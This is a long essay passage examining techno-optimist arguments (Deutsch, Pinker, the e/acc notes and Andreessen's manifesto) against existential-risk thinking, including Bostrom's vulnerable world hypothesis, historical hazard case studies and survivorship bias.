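In the 2010s techno-optimists relied more on history. People had eradicated smallpox, made flying safe and stopped the damage to the ozone layer, so it seemed reasonable to expect them to deal with the next danger too. David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and pioneer of quantum computing, gave a philosophical argument for this expectation and the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker gave a statistical one, both with more care than many of the people who quote them.

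### Deutsch's principle of optimism

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch proposed that "all evils are caused by insufficient knowledge". He argued that people can make any physical change the laws of nature don't forbid, once they know how. On this view, curing a sick person is a physical change that no law of nature forbids, so a cure is possible and only the knowledge of it is missing.

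Deutsch calls his optimism "a way of explaining failure, not prophesying success". He holds that every problem is soluble, but that people may not solve it soon enough, and that it would be a fallacy to expect that they always will. In a 2005 TED talk, he said that a supernova a few light years away would kill everyone, and that survival depends on "whether we create the relevant knowledge in time". He uses the term "blind optimism" for acting as if one knew that bad outcomes will not happen.

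He calls the precautionary principle "blind pessimism" and makes two arguments against it. The first is that a consistent believer in precaution should favour innovation. Past civilisations were so poor and ignorant that caution about innovation only left them more exposed, while innovating would always have helped them, and we cannot be sure that our own knowledge has no equally dangerous gaps. The second is that no precaution can prevent a disaster that nobody foresees. To deal with such disasters, he wants rapid scientific progress and as much wealth as possible, which is close to Wildavsky's resilience.

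Deutsch's main example in 2005 was climate change. He thought it was already too late to avoid, and wanted more work on cooling the planet and on living with higher temperatures. He added, wrongly, that the best available science in the 1970s had predicted a new ice age. A 2008 literature review by Thomas Peterson, William Connolley and John Fleck found 44 papers from 1965 to 1979 that pointed to warming and only seven that pointed to cooling. Many scientists had seen the problem coming and governments did little about it, so the failure to prevent it was not due only to a lack of scientific knowledge.

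If people can do anything that physics allows once they know how, they can also build any civilisation-ending weapon that physics allows. We cannot tell from this principle whether the weapon or the defence will come first. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel put the economist Tyler Cowen's version of this problem to Deutsch: destroying things costs much less than building them, so what happens when a new kind of bomb costs $60,000?

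Deutsch answered mainly with examples from history. Plagues once killed a third or more of the population in some places, and for most of human history a 10-kilometre asteroid would have wiped us out, whereas now, he said, it would "just mean higher taxation". He doubted that humanity could currently end civilisation even if it tried. The asteroid claim is too strong. In 2022 a NASA spacecraft shifted the orbit of an asteroid about 160 metres wide, but one 10 kilometres wide would have roughly 240,000 times the mass. We are safer from such asteroids mainly because astronomers have found nearly all those that come near Earth, and none is on course to hit us.

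Deutsch is less hostile to safeguards than his remarks on precaution suggest. When Patel asked about experiments that make viruses more dangerous in order to study them, Deutsch did not want to ban them. But he thought it might be reasonable to do research on laboratory security first, and he accepted that a pause until laboratories met a standard would be reasonable "in principle". He called this a scheduling problem. In Horgan's *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, he said his greatest worry was weapons of mass destruction in the hands of people with evil ideologies, and complained that nobody had a plan to defend against them.

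### Pinker on false alarms

Pinker's *Enlightenment Now* (2018) has 75 graphs, most of which show life getting longer, richer, safer or freer. Pinker's view that problems are solvable comes from Deutsch, as Aaronson noted in his review. In the chapter on existential threats, Pinker argues that alarm about them can itself do harm.

Part of that harm is fatalism. Torres, a critic of the chapter, quotes its evidence, a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries. A majority of respondents who thought our way of life would probably end within a century agreed that, with such bleak prospects, people should concentrate on taking care of themselves and their loved ones. The survey cannot show whether the belief or the fatalism came first, since people already inclined to give up may also be readier to believe in doom.

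Pinker treated nuclear war and climate change as real problems, and he supported measures to prevent nuclear war, such as a promise never to use nuclear weapons first. He was much less worried about a lone terrorist with a virus, because very few people want to kill at random on that scale and fewer still have the skill. In 2017 he accepted a bet from the astronomer Martin Rees, who predicted that by the end of 2020 a biological attack or accident would cause a million casualties within six months. Whether Rees won depends on whether the virus that causes COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory, which is still disputed.

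He was most dismissive about AI. Pinker (2019), in *Enlightenment Wars*, called an artificial general intelligence that displaces humans "a sci-fi fantasy". He thought neural networks had probably hit a wall, and observed that a translation network could not paraphrase a sentence or answer questions about it. Neural networks have since learned to do both, and much more. He also argued that a machine we could not direct and correct would not be "truly intelligent". That may be a sensible use of the word, but a machine without this sort of intelligence could still be capable enough to do enormous damage.

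The chapter's harshest critic was Émile Torres, who then published as Phil Torres. *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"* accuses Pinker of misrepresenting ideas, misquoting sources and cherry-picking data. One disputed example is Pinker's use of a remark by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that civil engineers don't talk about "building bridges that don't fall down", because that is simply what building bridges means. Pinker took this as reassurance that safety is a normal part of engineering. Russell, one of the best-known scientists to warn about AI, meant that his own field ought to work like that and did not yet do so. Torres repeated the general charge in *Salon* in January 2019, and Pinker replied on the biologist Jerry Coyne's blog in *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019).

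A more important objection is that graphs of deaths show what happened but not how likely something much worse was. A few wars account for most war deaths, so decades without a huge one may be weak evidence that the risk has fallen. The computer scientist Aaron Clauset tested this in 2018 on wars between states since 1823. He found that the relative peace since 1945 would have to last another 100 to 140 years before anyone could confidently distinguish it from luck.

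In his 2019 essay, Pinker answers the charge that he chose his data to suit his case by saying that he used the standard measures and showed every reversal in them. He also denies that progress is automatic. Problems are inevitable, he says, solutions create new ones, and the future "depends entirely on what we do now". This is a good answer to the charge of complacency, but it does not help with rare and enormous disasters, because none has yet happened that could appear in his graphs.

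### Four hazards that people removed or reduced

To learn anything about future catastrophes from the record of solved problems, we need to know how people solved those problems. Four of the most impressive successes came about in very different ways.

The danger of smallpox was obvious. The disease killed about three in ten of the people who caught it, and some 300 million people in the twentieth century alone. In 1796 Edward Jenner, an English country doctor, showed that infecting a boy with cowpox, a mild disease of cattle, protected him from smallpox. Parliament made vaccination compulsory for infants in England and Wales in 1853. Many parents hated the law, and tens of thousands of protesters marched against it in Leicester in 1885. From 1898 parents could refuse on grounds of conscience.

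By 1967 rich countries had been free of smallpox for years, but it still infected at least 10 million people a year elsewhere. That year the World Health Organization stepped up its campaign against the disease. It had a freeze-dried vaccine that survived tropical heat and a cheap forked needle that anybody could learn to use. It also had a better method, finding each outbreak quickly and vaccinating the people around it. The Soviet Union had proposed the campaign and gave much of the vaccine, and an American, D. A. Henderson, ran it. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977, 181 years after Jenner's experiment. The intensified campaign took about ten of those years and cost about $300 million.

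In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, found that adding a lead compound to petrol stopped engines from knocking. People had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. In October 1924 five workers who made the additive at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died of lead poisoning. At a government conference the next year, Alice Hamilton of Harvard and Yandell Henderson of Yale warned that exhaust fumes would slowly poison the public. An official committee saw no good grounds for a ban and asked for more research. The industry paid for most of that research over the next 40 years, and its chief scientist, Robert Kehoe, kept finding that the lead was harmless.

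Clair Patterson, a geochemist who had measured lead to work out the age of the Earth, broke that consensus in 1965. He estimated that Americans carried about 100 times the natural amount of lead in their bodies. The invention that helped most was the catalytic converter, which carmakers needed to meet the exhaust limits in the 1970 Clean Air Act. Lead ruins the converter, so most new American cars from 1975 needed unleaded petrol. The Environmental Protection Agency also ordered refiners to cut lead to protect health. The Ethyl Corporation, which made the additive, sued and lost in 1976, when a federal court held that the agency could act on a serious risk without waiting for proof of harm.

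The average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by 78% between the late 1970s and about 1990. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021, almost a century after the first deaths. Michael McFarland, Matt Hauer and Aaron Reuben estimated in 2022 that the fuel had lowered the IQs of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, a loss that nobody can now reverse.

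**The ozone layer.** Midgley also led the team that developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) for refrigerators in 1928. CFCs were safer than earlier coolants, which were poisonous or could catch fire. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs would drift up to the stratosphere and destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. The manufacturers, led by DuPont, said the theory lacked proof. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, but DuPont cut back its search for substitutes a few years later, when wider regulation seemed unlikely.

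In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling by more than a third each spring. Governments agreed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, only 13 years after the first warning. It required countries to cut CFCs by half. Later amendments ended production in rich countries by 1996 and in poorer ones by 2010, with a fund to help the poorer countries pay for the change. DuPont began to support international limits in 1986, and the chemical companies soon had substitutes to sell. United Nations scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 state around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica. In a 2009 model by Paul Newman and colleagues, two-thirds of the world's ozone disappeared by 2065 if nobody acted.

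Every airliner crash draws attention to the hazard, yet manufacturers have resisted costly changes. In 1972 the cargo door of a DC-10 blew open over Ontario, and the pilots barely managed to land. US officials wanted to order a repair but settled for a voluntary agreement with the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas. In March 1974 the cargo door of another DC-10 blew open near Paris, and all 346 people on board died. The regulator then made the changes compulsory.

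The engineer Don Bateman invented a device that warns pilots when they are about to fly into the ground. US regulators required it on large airliners after a jet hit a Virginia mountain in December 1974, killing 92 people. In 1976 they also set up a system through which crews could report their own mistakes in confidence. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra found that the worldwide risk of death fell from one for every 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–1977 to one for every 13.7 million in 2018–2022, a 39-fold improvement. But two new Boeing 737 MAX jets crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after the regulator had left much of the safety checking to Boeing.

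In all four cases, technology made the solution possible. Nobody could have eradicated smallpox without a vaccine, and governments would probably not have given up refrigeration to save the ozone layer. But the technology seldom spread far enough by itself. The smallpox vaccine existed for 171 years before the final campaign. General Motors' researchers knew in the 1920s that ethanol also prevented knocking, but the company could not patent it. Companies developed much of the technology to replace CFCs because of regulation, since they had little reason to develop a substitute until they expected a ban.

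Legal liability helped mostly with aircraft safety, because investigators can establish the cause of a crash and families know whom to sue. A child with lead in her blood could not show which refinery it came from, and someone with skin cancer caused by thinner ozone could not show which company's chemicals were responsible. Lawsuits would also be impossible after human extinction, since no one would be left to bring them.

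In each of these cases, people also had time, which they may not have in a future catastrophe. Each hazard did limited or gradual harm that people could study, and they had decades to correct their mistakes. Some of this was luck. Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in chemistry with Molina and Rowland, pointed out that bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently than chlorine. If the industry had built its products on bromine, he thought, there would have been an ozone hole everywhere and in every season in the 1970s, probably before anyone understood the cause.

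### Bostrom's urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, compares invention to drawing balls from a huge urn, with no way to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning harmful or mixed. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom credits luck for this, not careful policy.

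Smallpox no longer occurs in nature, but people could bring it back, because the knowledge of how to make such viruses is spreading. In 2017 a Canadian team led by David Evans recreated the extinct horsepox virus, a close relative of smallpox, from mail-order DNA for about $100,000.

Bostrom hypothesises that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point gain capabilities that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless it "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation here means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, now more than a billion people, or a fall of over half in world output that lasts more than a decade. The default condition is roughly the present one and has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law. The world has no reliable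 way to make states cooperate when their security is at stake. And people's motives vary widely. Many act out of self-interest, and a few, whom he calls "the apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly as a result.

He distinguishes four ways in which a technology could be a black ball:

- **Type 1, "easy nukes".** The technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the few people who want mass destruction can bring it about. Suppose that the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had found that anyone could set one off with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Ease and destructiveness trade off. If five people had to work for a year to make one small bomb, most cities would probably survive, but if the same effort produced a virus that killed billions, a single success would be enough.
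- **Type 2a, "safe first strike".** Powerful states gain a strong incentive to do terrible damage. In the Cold War, each side knew that the other's submarines would survive an attack and retaliate. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, whoever struck first might have escaped, and mutual fear could have started a war.
- **Type 2b, "worse global warming".** Very many people each have a reason to do something slightly harmful, and the harm adds up. Bostrom imagines a climate so sensitive that ordinary emissions would warm it by 15 or 20°C.
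- **Type 0, "surprising strangelets".** People go ahead carefully and in good faith, but the technology has a hidden flaw. His example is a physics experiment that unexpectedly converts the Earth into an exotic form of matter.

A physics experiment is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but experts have made the kind of mistake that could lead to one. During the Manhattan Project, scientists correctly calculated that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. But in 1954, American scientists calculated that the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test would yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not take part in the reaction.

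Bostrom considers the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

### How to stabilise a vulnerable world

Bostrom considers four responses. The first is to restrict technology. He rejects a general halt, which he thinks would be unrealistic and so harmful that it would itself be an existential catastrophe. He does favour slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, a policy he calls differential technological development. For example, he would discourage research on using lasers to enrich uranium, because slightly cheaper nuclear power does not justify making nuclear weapons easier to build. The policy gives people more time to prepare, but it fails if a good defence is much harder to invent than the weapon.

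The second response is to change what people want. That could help if only a few governments had the dangerous technology, but it would do little against Type 1. He estimates that halving the number of would-be destroyers might reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%, because some weapons would need only one user.

He has more hope for the other two, extremely effective policing and strong global governance. To show what such policing could involve, he describes a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones around the neck. AI analyzes the recordings and alerts human officers to anything suspicious. He estimates that this would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. Policing cannot restrain states, so Types 2a and 2b would need an institution able to make every government comply.

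Bostrom argues against waiting until a real black ball appears, because there may then be too little time to respond. A laboratory might publish a result one week, and a blogger might explain the next week how anyone could use it to kill millions. Nobody can build a reliable surveillance system in a few days. Treaties are also slow: after decades of effort, governments had still not removed the danger of nuclear war, although everyone agreed that it was real.

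He concedes that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and make ordinary people afraid to say anything unusual. He also concedes that a world government could fall to a bad ideology and never allow anyone to try an alternative. He does not say whether the benefits outweigh these dangers, and he mentions partial measures for particular hazards. For example, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that laboratories would not need their own machines.

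### The optimists' replies

Deutsch answered Bostrom on the same podcast. He rejected the urn analogy because "every white ball you take out" reduces the number of black ones left. A society with better vaccines, for example, has less to fear from a new virus. He admitted that this is not a law of nature and that the next ball could be black.

Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, takes Bostrom's hypothesis seriously, but one of his points supports Deutsch here: physics alone does not determine whether a simple recipe for mass destruction exists. A virus causes a pandemic only if people's immune systems cannot deal with it, so we can sometimes keep a discovery from being catastrophic by acting before anyone makes it.

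How much this helps depends on how fast the danger falls. If every invention carries the same small risk, a society that keeps inventing will almost certainly destroy itself in the end. But the society in the earlier example, which starts with a 0.1% risk per trial and halves it after every hundred trials, has about an 82% chance of surviving 1,000 trials. Its chance of surviving any larger number is almost the same, because nearly all the danger comes early. Deutsch's claim, if true, could therefore mean probable survival instead of eventual ruin. But white balls can also make black ones easier to reach. Cheap DNA synthesis speeds up vaccine design, and it also let Evans's team rebuild a virus.

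Optimists' second reply is the ozone layer. CFCs were close to a Type 2b problem, with millions of people each doing a little damage, and governments solved it without creating a world police force or making everyone wear a camera. It helped that only a few companies made the chemicals and that they could sell substitutes at a reasonable price. Carbon dioxide has been much harder to control. The ozone case shows that the default condition can cope with some serious vulnerabilities, but not that it can cope with all of them, and it has no bearing on Type 1.

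The strongest reply is that Bostrom's remedy might replace one existential risk with another. He counts the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects as an existential catastrophe even if everyone survives, and a worldwide tyranny with perfect surveillance could fit that description. Deutsch's theory adds a reason to fear such a tyranny, because he thinks that societies survive by criticising and correcting their mistakes, and that those which suppress criticism are helpless when a new problem comes. Milan Ćirković, an astronomer who writes on global risks, argues in a reply to Bostrom that preventing totalitarianism should have extra priority. Heavier surveillance and policing, even if well meant, could also drive more people to extremes and so enlarge the group that Bostrom wants to stop.

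Innocent people would also suffer. Bostrom imagines a public so frightened by the loss of several cities that it would accept jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Anyone who proposes such a system should have to show that narrower measures, such as controls on DNA synthesis, would not be enough, and nobody has shown this for most known hazards.

### What survivors can learn from surviving

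Humanity has survived everything so far, but *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, by Max Tegmark and Bostrom, explains that observers can only ever find that their own species has survived up to the time when they look. The societies that survived all 1,000 trials in the earlier example were in the same position.

*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) uses a simple model to show the effect. Let *P* be the probability that a certain catastrophe struck in some past period, and *Q* the probability that observers like us would exist afterwards if it did. Observers who look back will find such a catastrophe in their past with probability:

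*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*)

Suppose that a catastrophe had a true probability of 50% and that observers had a 10% chance of existing afterwards. About 9% of the worlds with observers would then have the catastrophe in their past, and people who took their history at face value would underestimate the danger by a factor of more than five. If observers had no chance of existing afterwards, none would ever find the catastrophe in their past, however likely it was.

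By the same formula, the bias nearly vanishes if a disaster leaves most people alive, because *Q* is then close to one. A disaster at Bostrom's threshold of 15% dead would leave 85% of humanity alive. The fact that no war or plague has killed a billion people since 1945 is therefore real evidence, and optimists can fairly cite it.

The 81 years without a nuclear war from 1945 to 2026 are still rather weak evidence that the risk is low, because the period is short. If the annual risk had been 3.6%, the chance of avoiding nuclear war for that long would have been about 5%, so we can be fairly confident that the average risk was lower. But an annual risk of 1% is easily consistent with the record, and at that rate the chance of a nuclear war within a century would be about 63%.

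Philosophers disagree about how strongly humanity's survival suggests that the risk of extinction is low. Suppose our world is equally likely to be safe, with a 0.1% risk of extinction per century, or dangerous, with a 50% risk. The chance of surviving two centuries is 99.8% in the safe world and 25% in the dangerous one, so after surviving that long we should, on an ordinary calculation, be about 80% confident that our world is safe. The philosopher John Leslie gave an example that supports this reasoning. A prisoner who survives a firing squad could not have observed his own death, but he still has good reason to suspect that the marksmen meant to miss.

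Others reply that we must take our existence as given, since otherwise nobody would be considering the question. On that view, two centuries of survival are not evidence either way, and we should stay at 50%. The ordinary calculation seems more natural for a risk that arose during our own lifetimes, but even that is not very comforting. An optimist who is 80% sure that the world is safe should still put the chance of extinction in the next century at about 10%.

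Scientists can sometimes avoid survivorship bias by using evidence that survival does not distort. Tegmark and Bostrom used the age of the Earth. If cosmic disasters often sterilised planets, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before the disasters had time to happen. The Earth formed fairly late, so they concluded that such disasters strike less than once in a billion years. In 2019, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall used the 200,000 years our species has existed to estimate the risk of extinction from all natural causes. They put the annual chance below one in 14,000, and probably below one in 87,000, and found that survivorship bias was unlikely to have distorted the result much.

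That long record is reassuring about asteroids and volcanoes, but not about new weapons. Some people argue that if an easy route to destruction existed, it would have occurred naturally by now. Nielsen answers that natural processes combine matter at random and have produced hardly any of the possible combinations, whereas a scientist who understands the material can go straight to the dangerous ones. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and magnesium sands, each grain sealed in a thin, inert coat. Fire would be almost unknown there, and any reasonable inhabitant would think a great fire impossible. But magnesium burns in carbon dioxide once it is hot enough, so the first chemist to produce some oxygen and a strong spark could burn the whole planet.

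## What the accelerationist manifestos of 2022 and 2023 assert

Deutsch and Pinker both denied that progress was guaranteed, but the two manifestos that made accelerationism famous were much less cautious. The first, from July 2022, argues from thermodynamics, the physics of heat and energy, and the second, from October 2023, mainly from economics. Both conclude that people should develop technology, above all AI, as fast as they can.

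### The argument from thermodynamics

Guillaume Verdon announced effective accelerationism on Twitter in May 2022 under the name Beff Jezos, though some accounts date it to late 2022. Nadia Asparouhova writes in *Tech Strikes Back* (The New Atlantis, 2024) that it grew out of late-night voice chats during the Covid pandemic among engineers who felt stifled at large technology companies. The name mocks effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has long funded AI safety research. In *Twitter Spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (diyhpl.us, 2023), a transcript of a conversation that included Andreessen, Verdon recalls that the group bonded when they "started ripping on EAs and AI safety".

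*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Beff Jezos and bayeslord, 2022) sets out the reasoning in a quickly assembled list of short points. Both names are pseudonyms. *Forbes* identified Beff Jezos as Guillaume Verdon in December 2023, against his will.

Verdon is a Canadian physicist who founded and runs the AI chip company Extropic. Generative AI works by drawing at random from probability distributions. A language model, for example, gives each possible next word a probability and then picks one. Ordinary chips use energy to suppress electrical noise and then more energy to imitate randomness by calculation. Extropic's *TSU 101* (2025) describes a "thermodynamic sampling unit" that takes the settings of a probability distribution and returns random samples from it. The randomness comes from noise in the chip's transistors, which the company hopes will let it run generative AI on far less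 energy. Extropic would gain if people accepted Verdon's philosophy, which is a reason to check the argument but not evidence that it is wrong.

The argument goes roughly like this:

1. When a source of energy drives matter, the matter can rearrange itself to capture more of that energy. The physicist Jeremy England calls this dissipative adaptation. Verdon and bayeslord infer that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and turns it into more entropy.
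2. Living things copy themselves because more copies use up free energy faster, so evolution is a special case of the same principle.
3. Intelligence is a quicker kind of adaptation, which lets an organism find patterns that help it get resources.
4. Companies and states are "meta-organisms" made of many agents. Capitalism moves resources to the ones that are most useful to civilisation, so capitalism is a form of intelligence too.
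5. Many competing experiments adapt better than control from above, because planners have poor information and their models are too simple.
6. People should therefore help the whole process to speed up, let markets find uses for new technology, and spread intelligence beyond the solar system, probably in machines.

The physics does not support the first step in the form they give it. England built on a result by the chemist Gavin Crooks, which compares the chance that a process happens with the chance that it runs backwards:

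P(forwards) / P(backwards) = e^(Δ*S*/*k*)

Here Δ*S* is the entropy that the process produces and *k* is a constant of nature. A process that produces a lot of entropy is almost impossible to reverse, which is why smoke and ash never turn back into a log. But the equation does not imply that such a process is likely to start. A log can lie in a shed for decades, surrounded by oxygen, although burning it would release plenty of energy. Physicists have found dissipative adaptation in some driven systems, but this does not establish a law about where the universe is heading.

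How much energy a system uses up also doesn't indicate how intelligent it is. The Sun radiates about 20 trillion times as much power as all of humanity uses, and a forest fire releases energy much faster than the forest did. Verdon and bayeslord could reply that they mean the energy a system uses to maintain itself and grow. That is a more sensible thing to care about, but nothing in physics gives it special status.

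The fifth step relies on a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher, which is roughly that natural selection raises a population's average fitness faster when fitness varies more within it. Suppose that half the companies in an industry grow by 10% a year and the other half, equally large at the start, don't grow at all. The industry grows by 5% in the first year and by about 5.24% in the second, because the faster companies now make up more of it. If every company had grown by 5%, the industry's growth rate would have stayed at 5%. This is a good argument for competition, but it works only because there are many companies and the others survive when one fails, so it doesn't justify taking a risk that everyone shares.

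### From what the universe does to what people should do

Up to this point, Verdon and bayeslord describe, rightly or wrongly, how the world works. They move to what people ought to do in a single sentence of *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, where they write that one goal of the movement is to "help [the adaptive process's] acceleration rather than attempt to decelerate it". Later they call this following the "will of the universe".

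In 1740 the philosopher David Hume pointed out that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. To derive a duty from thermodynamics, Verdon and bayeslord must also assume that whatever thermodynamics favours is good, and they give no argument for this. A reader who commented on the notes imagined a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because her body will return useful nutrients to the soil. The doctor is right about the chemistry, but nobody would accept it as a reason to let her die.

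According to a contributor to the forum discussion *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, supporters tend to answer this objection by saying that fighting the universe is pointless because you will lose. But a movement to speed the process up is unnecessary if nobody can slow it down, and if people can slow it down, they still need a reason not to.

The notes also say that the movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" and that it is self-centred to insist that intelligence should stay human. They say there is no need to worry that unconscious machines will replace conscious beings, because consciousness should give those beings an evolutionary advantage. This is an empirical guess, and nobody knows whether it is true.

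Some critics take this to mean that the movement would accept human extinction. A commenter on *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* (2023), an essay by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, calls that a smear. The commenter says Verdon doesn't expect AI to kill everyone, because he believes markets will keep AI aligned with what people want. This seems fair to Verdon. It also means that the practical disagreement is mostly about markets and has little to do with thermodynamics.

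### Andreessen's chain

Andreessen published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* on 16 October 2023. Its list of "patron saints" begins with the Twitter accounts of Beff Jezos and bayeslord. Both manifestos draw on Nick Land, a British philosopher of accelerationism. Andreessen uses Land's phrase "techno-capital machine" for the combination of technology and markets.

The economist Noah Smith endorsed the manifesto with reservations in *Thoughts on techno-optimism*. He began by separating positive optimism, about what will happen, from normative optimism, about whether it is good. Andreessen seldom separates the two. Many of his sentences begin "We believe", whether they state a definition, a factual claim that evidence could disprove, or a value. But his statements form a fairly clear chain when put in order.

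Andreessen's "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" starts by defining growth as progress. It also makes the factual claim that "everything good is downstream of growth", which is too strong. Costa Ricans, for example, live about two years longer than Americans on roughly a third of the income. Just before that claim, Andreessen quotes a much more careful remark by the economist Paul Collier, that growth is "not a cure-all" but its absence is "a kill-all". The evidence that richer societies are safer supports something like Collier's version.

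Next, Andreessen says that growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Since populations are starting to shrink and resources have limits, "the only perpetual source of growth is technology". This is close to mainstream economics. In the standard model, which Robert Solow published in 1956, output *Y* depends on capital *K*, labour *L* and the level of technology *A*:

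*Y* = *A* × *K*^α × *L*^(1−α)

If α is about a third, doubling the machines and buildings per worker raises output per worker by only 26%. The next doubling gives another 26% but requires twice as many new machines, so investment alone cannot keep growth going, and only *A* can. In 1957 Solow estimated that about seven-eighths of the growth in American output per hour from 1909 to 1949 came from technical change. But economists measure growth in *A* as whatever growth remains after counting capital and labour, so it also includes the effects of things like better schools and honest courts. If "technology" means all of that, Andreessen's claim is true almost by definition, but it is no longer about the sort of thing that venture capitalists fund.

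Andreessen's third subject is markets. He follows the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among millions of people and that no central planner can collect it. He adds that innovators keep only about 2% of the value they create. Both claims are empirical, and the record of planned economies strongly supports the first. His claim that "markets prevent monopolies and cartels" is also empirical, but it is false as stated. In August 2024 a US federal court found that Google had an illegal monopoly in internet search. More important for catastrophes, Andreessen does not discuss externalities, the harms that a sale does to people who are not party to it. For example, leaded petrol harmed other people, but drivers and oil companies were content with it, and the market gave them little reason to stop using it.

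The fourth link is a feedback loop in which better AI helps people produce cheaper energy, and cheaper energy lets them run more AI. Andreessen wants to drive intelligence and energy "both to infinity", until all goods are as cheap as pencils and Earth can support 50 billion people or more. The loop is an empirical hypothesis, plausible within limits, whereas the wish for as much intelligence and energy as possible is a value.

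The limits to energy growth are closer than Andreessen suggests. He wants everyone to use as much energy as Americans do, and then 1,000 times as much. Americans use about 9 kilowatts each, counting all fuels. Eight billion people at 1,000 times that rate would use about 7 × 10¹⁶ watts, or roughly 40% of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Nearly all of that energy would end up as heat. If it came from nuclear fission and fusion, as he proposes, a simple heat balance implies that the planet would warm by about 30°C even without carbon emissions. People could avoid this by moving most of their industry into space, but Andreessen does not mention that condition when he says that energy use need not grow "to the detriment of the natural environment".

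He concludes that slowing down is the real danger. He says that societies "grow or die", and he calls deaths that AI could have prevented, had it not been slowed, a form of murder. Japan is a difficult case for the first claim because its economy has grown by less than 1% a year on average since the early 1990s, yet it is still rich and peaceful and has one of the highest life expectancies in the world. One could answer that Japan has benefited from growth elsewhere, or that 30 years is too short a test.

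In the best-known sentence of his manifesto, Andreessen writes that there is no material problem, natural or man-made, that "cannot be solved with more technology". The claim has no deadline, so no unsolved problem could refute it. Deutsch holds a similar principle but warns that the solution may come too late. One of Andreessen's examples is "We had a problem of pandemics, so we invented vaccines." He wrote this less than four years after the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Scientists produced vaccines within a year, and the vaccines saved millions of lives, but the World Health Organization estimates that nearly 15 million people died because of the pandemic in its first two years.

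### The list of enemies

Andreessen says his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people. He thinks a "mass demoralization campaign" has run for six decades "against technology and against life", and he gives it 12 names. Some concern the environment, such as "sustainability" and "de-growth", and some business ethics, such as "social responsibility". The rest are names for attempts to prevent harm: "existential risk", "risk management", "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and the precautionary principle. He then gives a longer list of enemies, including stagnation, central planning, monopolies and regulatory capture.

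Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023) lists "risk management" and "trust and safety" among the ideas it opposes. Both are odd targets, because every bank and airline manages risk, and "trust and safety" is the tech industry's term for keeping fraud, harassment and child abuse off online platforms.

On one reading, he rejects precaution as such. He writes that he believes "in risk, in leaps into the unknown", and that society must jettison the precautionary principle "with extreme prejudice". He calls the ideas on the list "zombie ideas" and says many of them derive from communism. He mentions no form of risk management that he would keep.

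On the other reading, he objects only to what people do in the name of precaution. He puts the 12 terms in quotation marks and says the campaign operates under these names, so his target could be officials who use "safety" as a pretext for control. The best evidence is an interview he gave soon afterwards, Pethokoukis's *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism*, where he said, "All new technologies bring risks," and praised an earlier age that set out to "harness the good" and "deal with the bad". He also argued that people sincerely worried about AI were serving as a front for large companies that wanted rules to keep out smaller rivals.

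Andreessen probably believes something closer to the milder reading, although his wording fits the harsher one better. In the interview he defined the precautionary principle as a ban on any technology that nobody has proved harmless, and called it a "universal solvent" that could stop anything. That definition fits the Wingspread version at its strictest, but not the Rio version. Even on the milder reading, his readers can't tell which kinds of risk management he would accept and which he calls an enemy.

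### Utopia, testing and catastrophe

The manifesto makes some concessions. Andreessen admits that machines take some choices away from people, and he sees no conflict between profits and a welfare system that protects the vulnerable. He insists that "we are not Utopians" and says he holds what the economist Thomas Sowell calls the constrained vision, which Andreessen takes to mean accepting people as they are and "testing ideas empirically".

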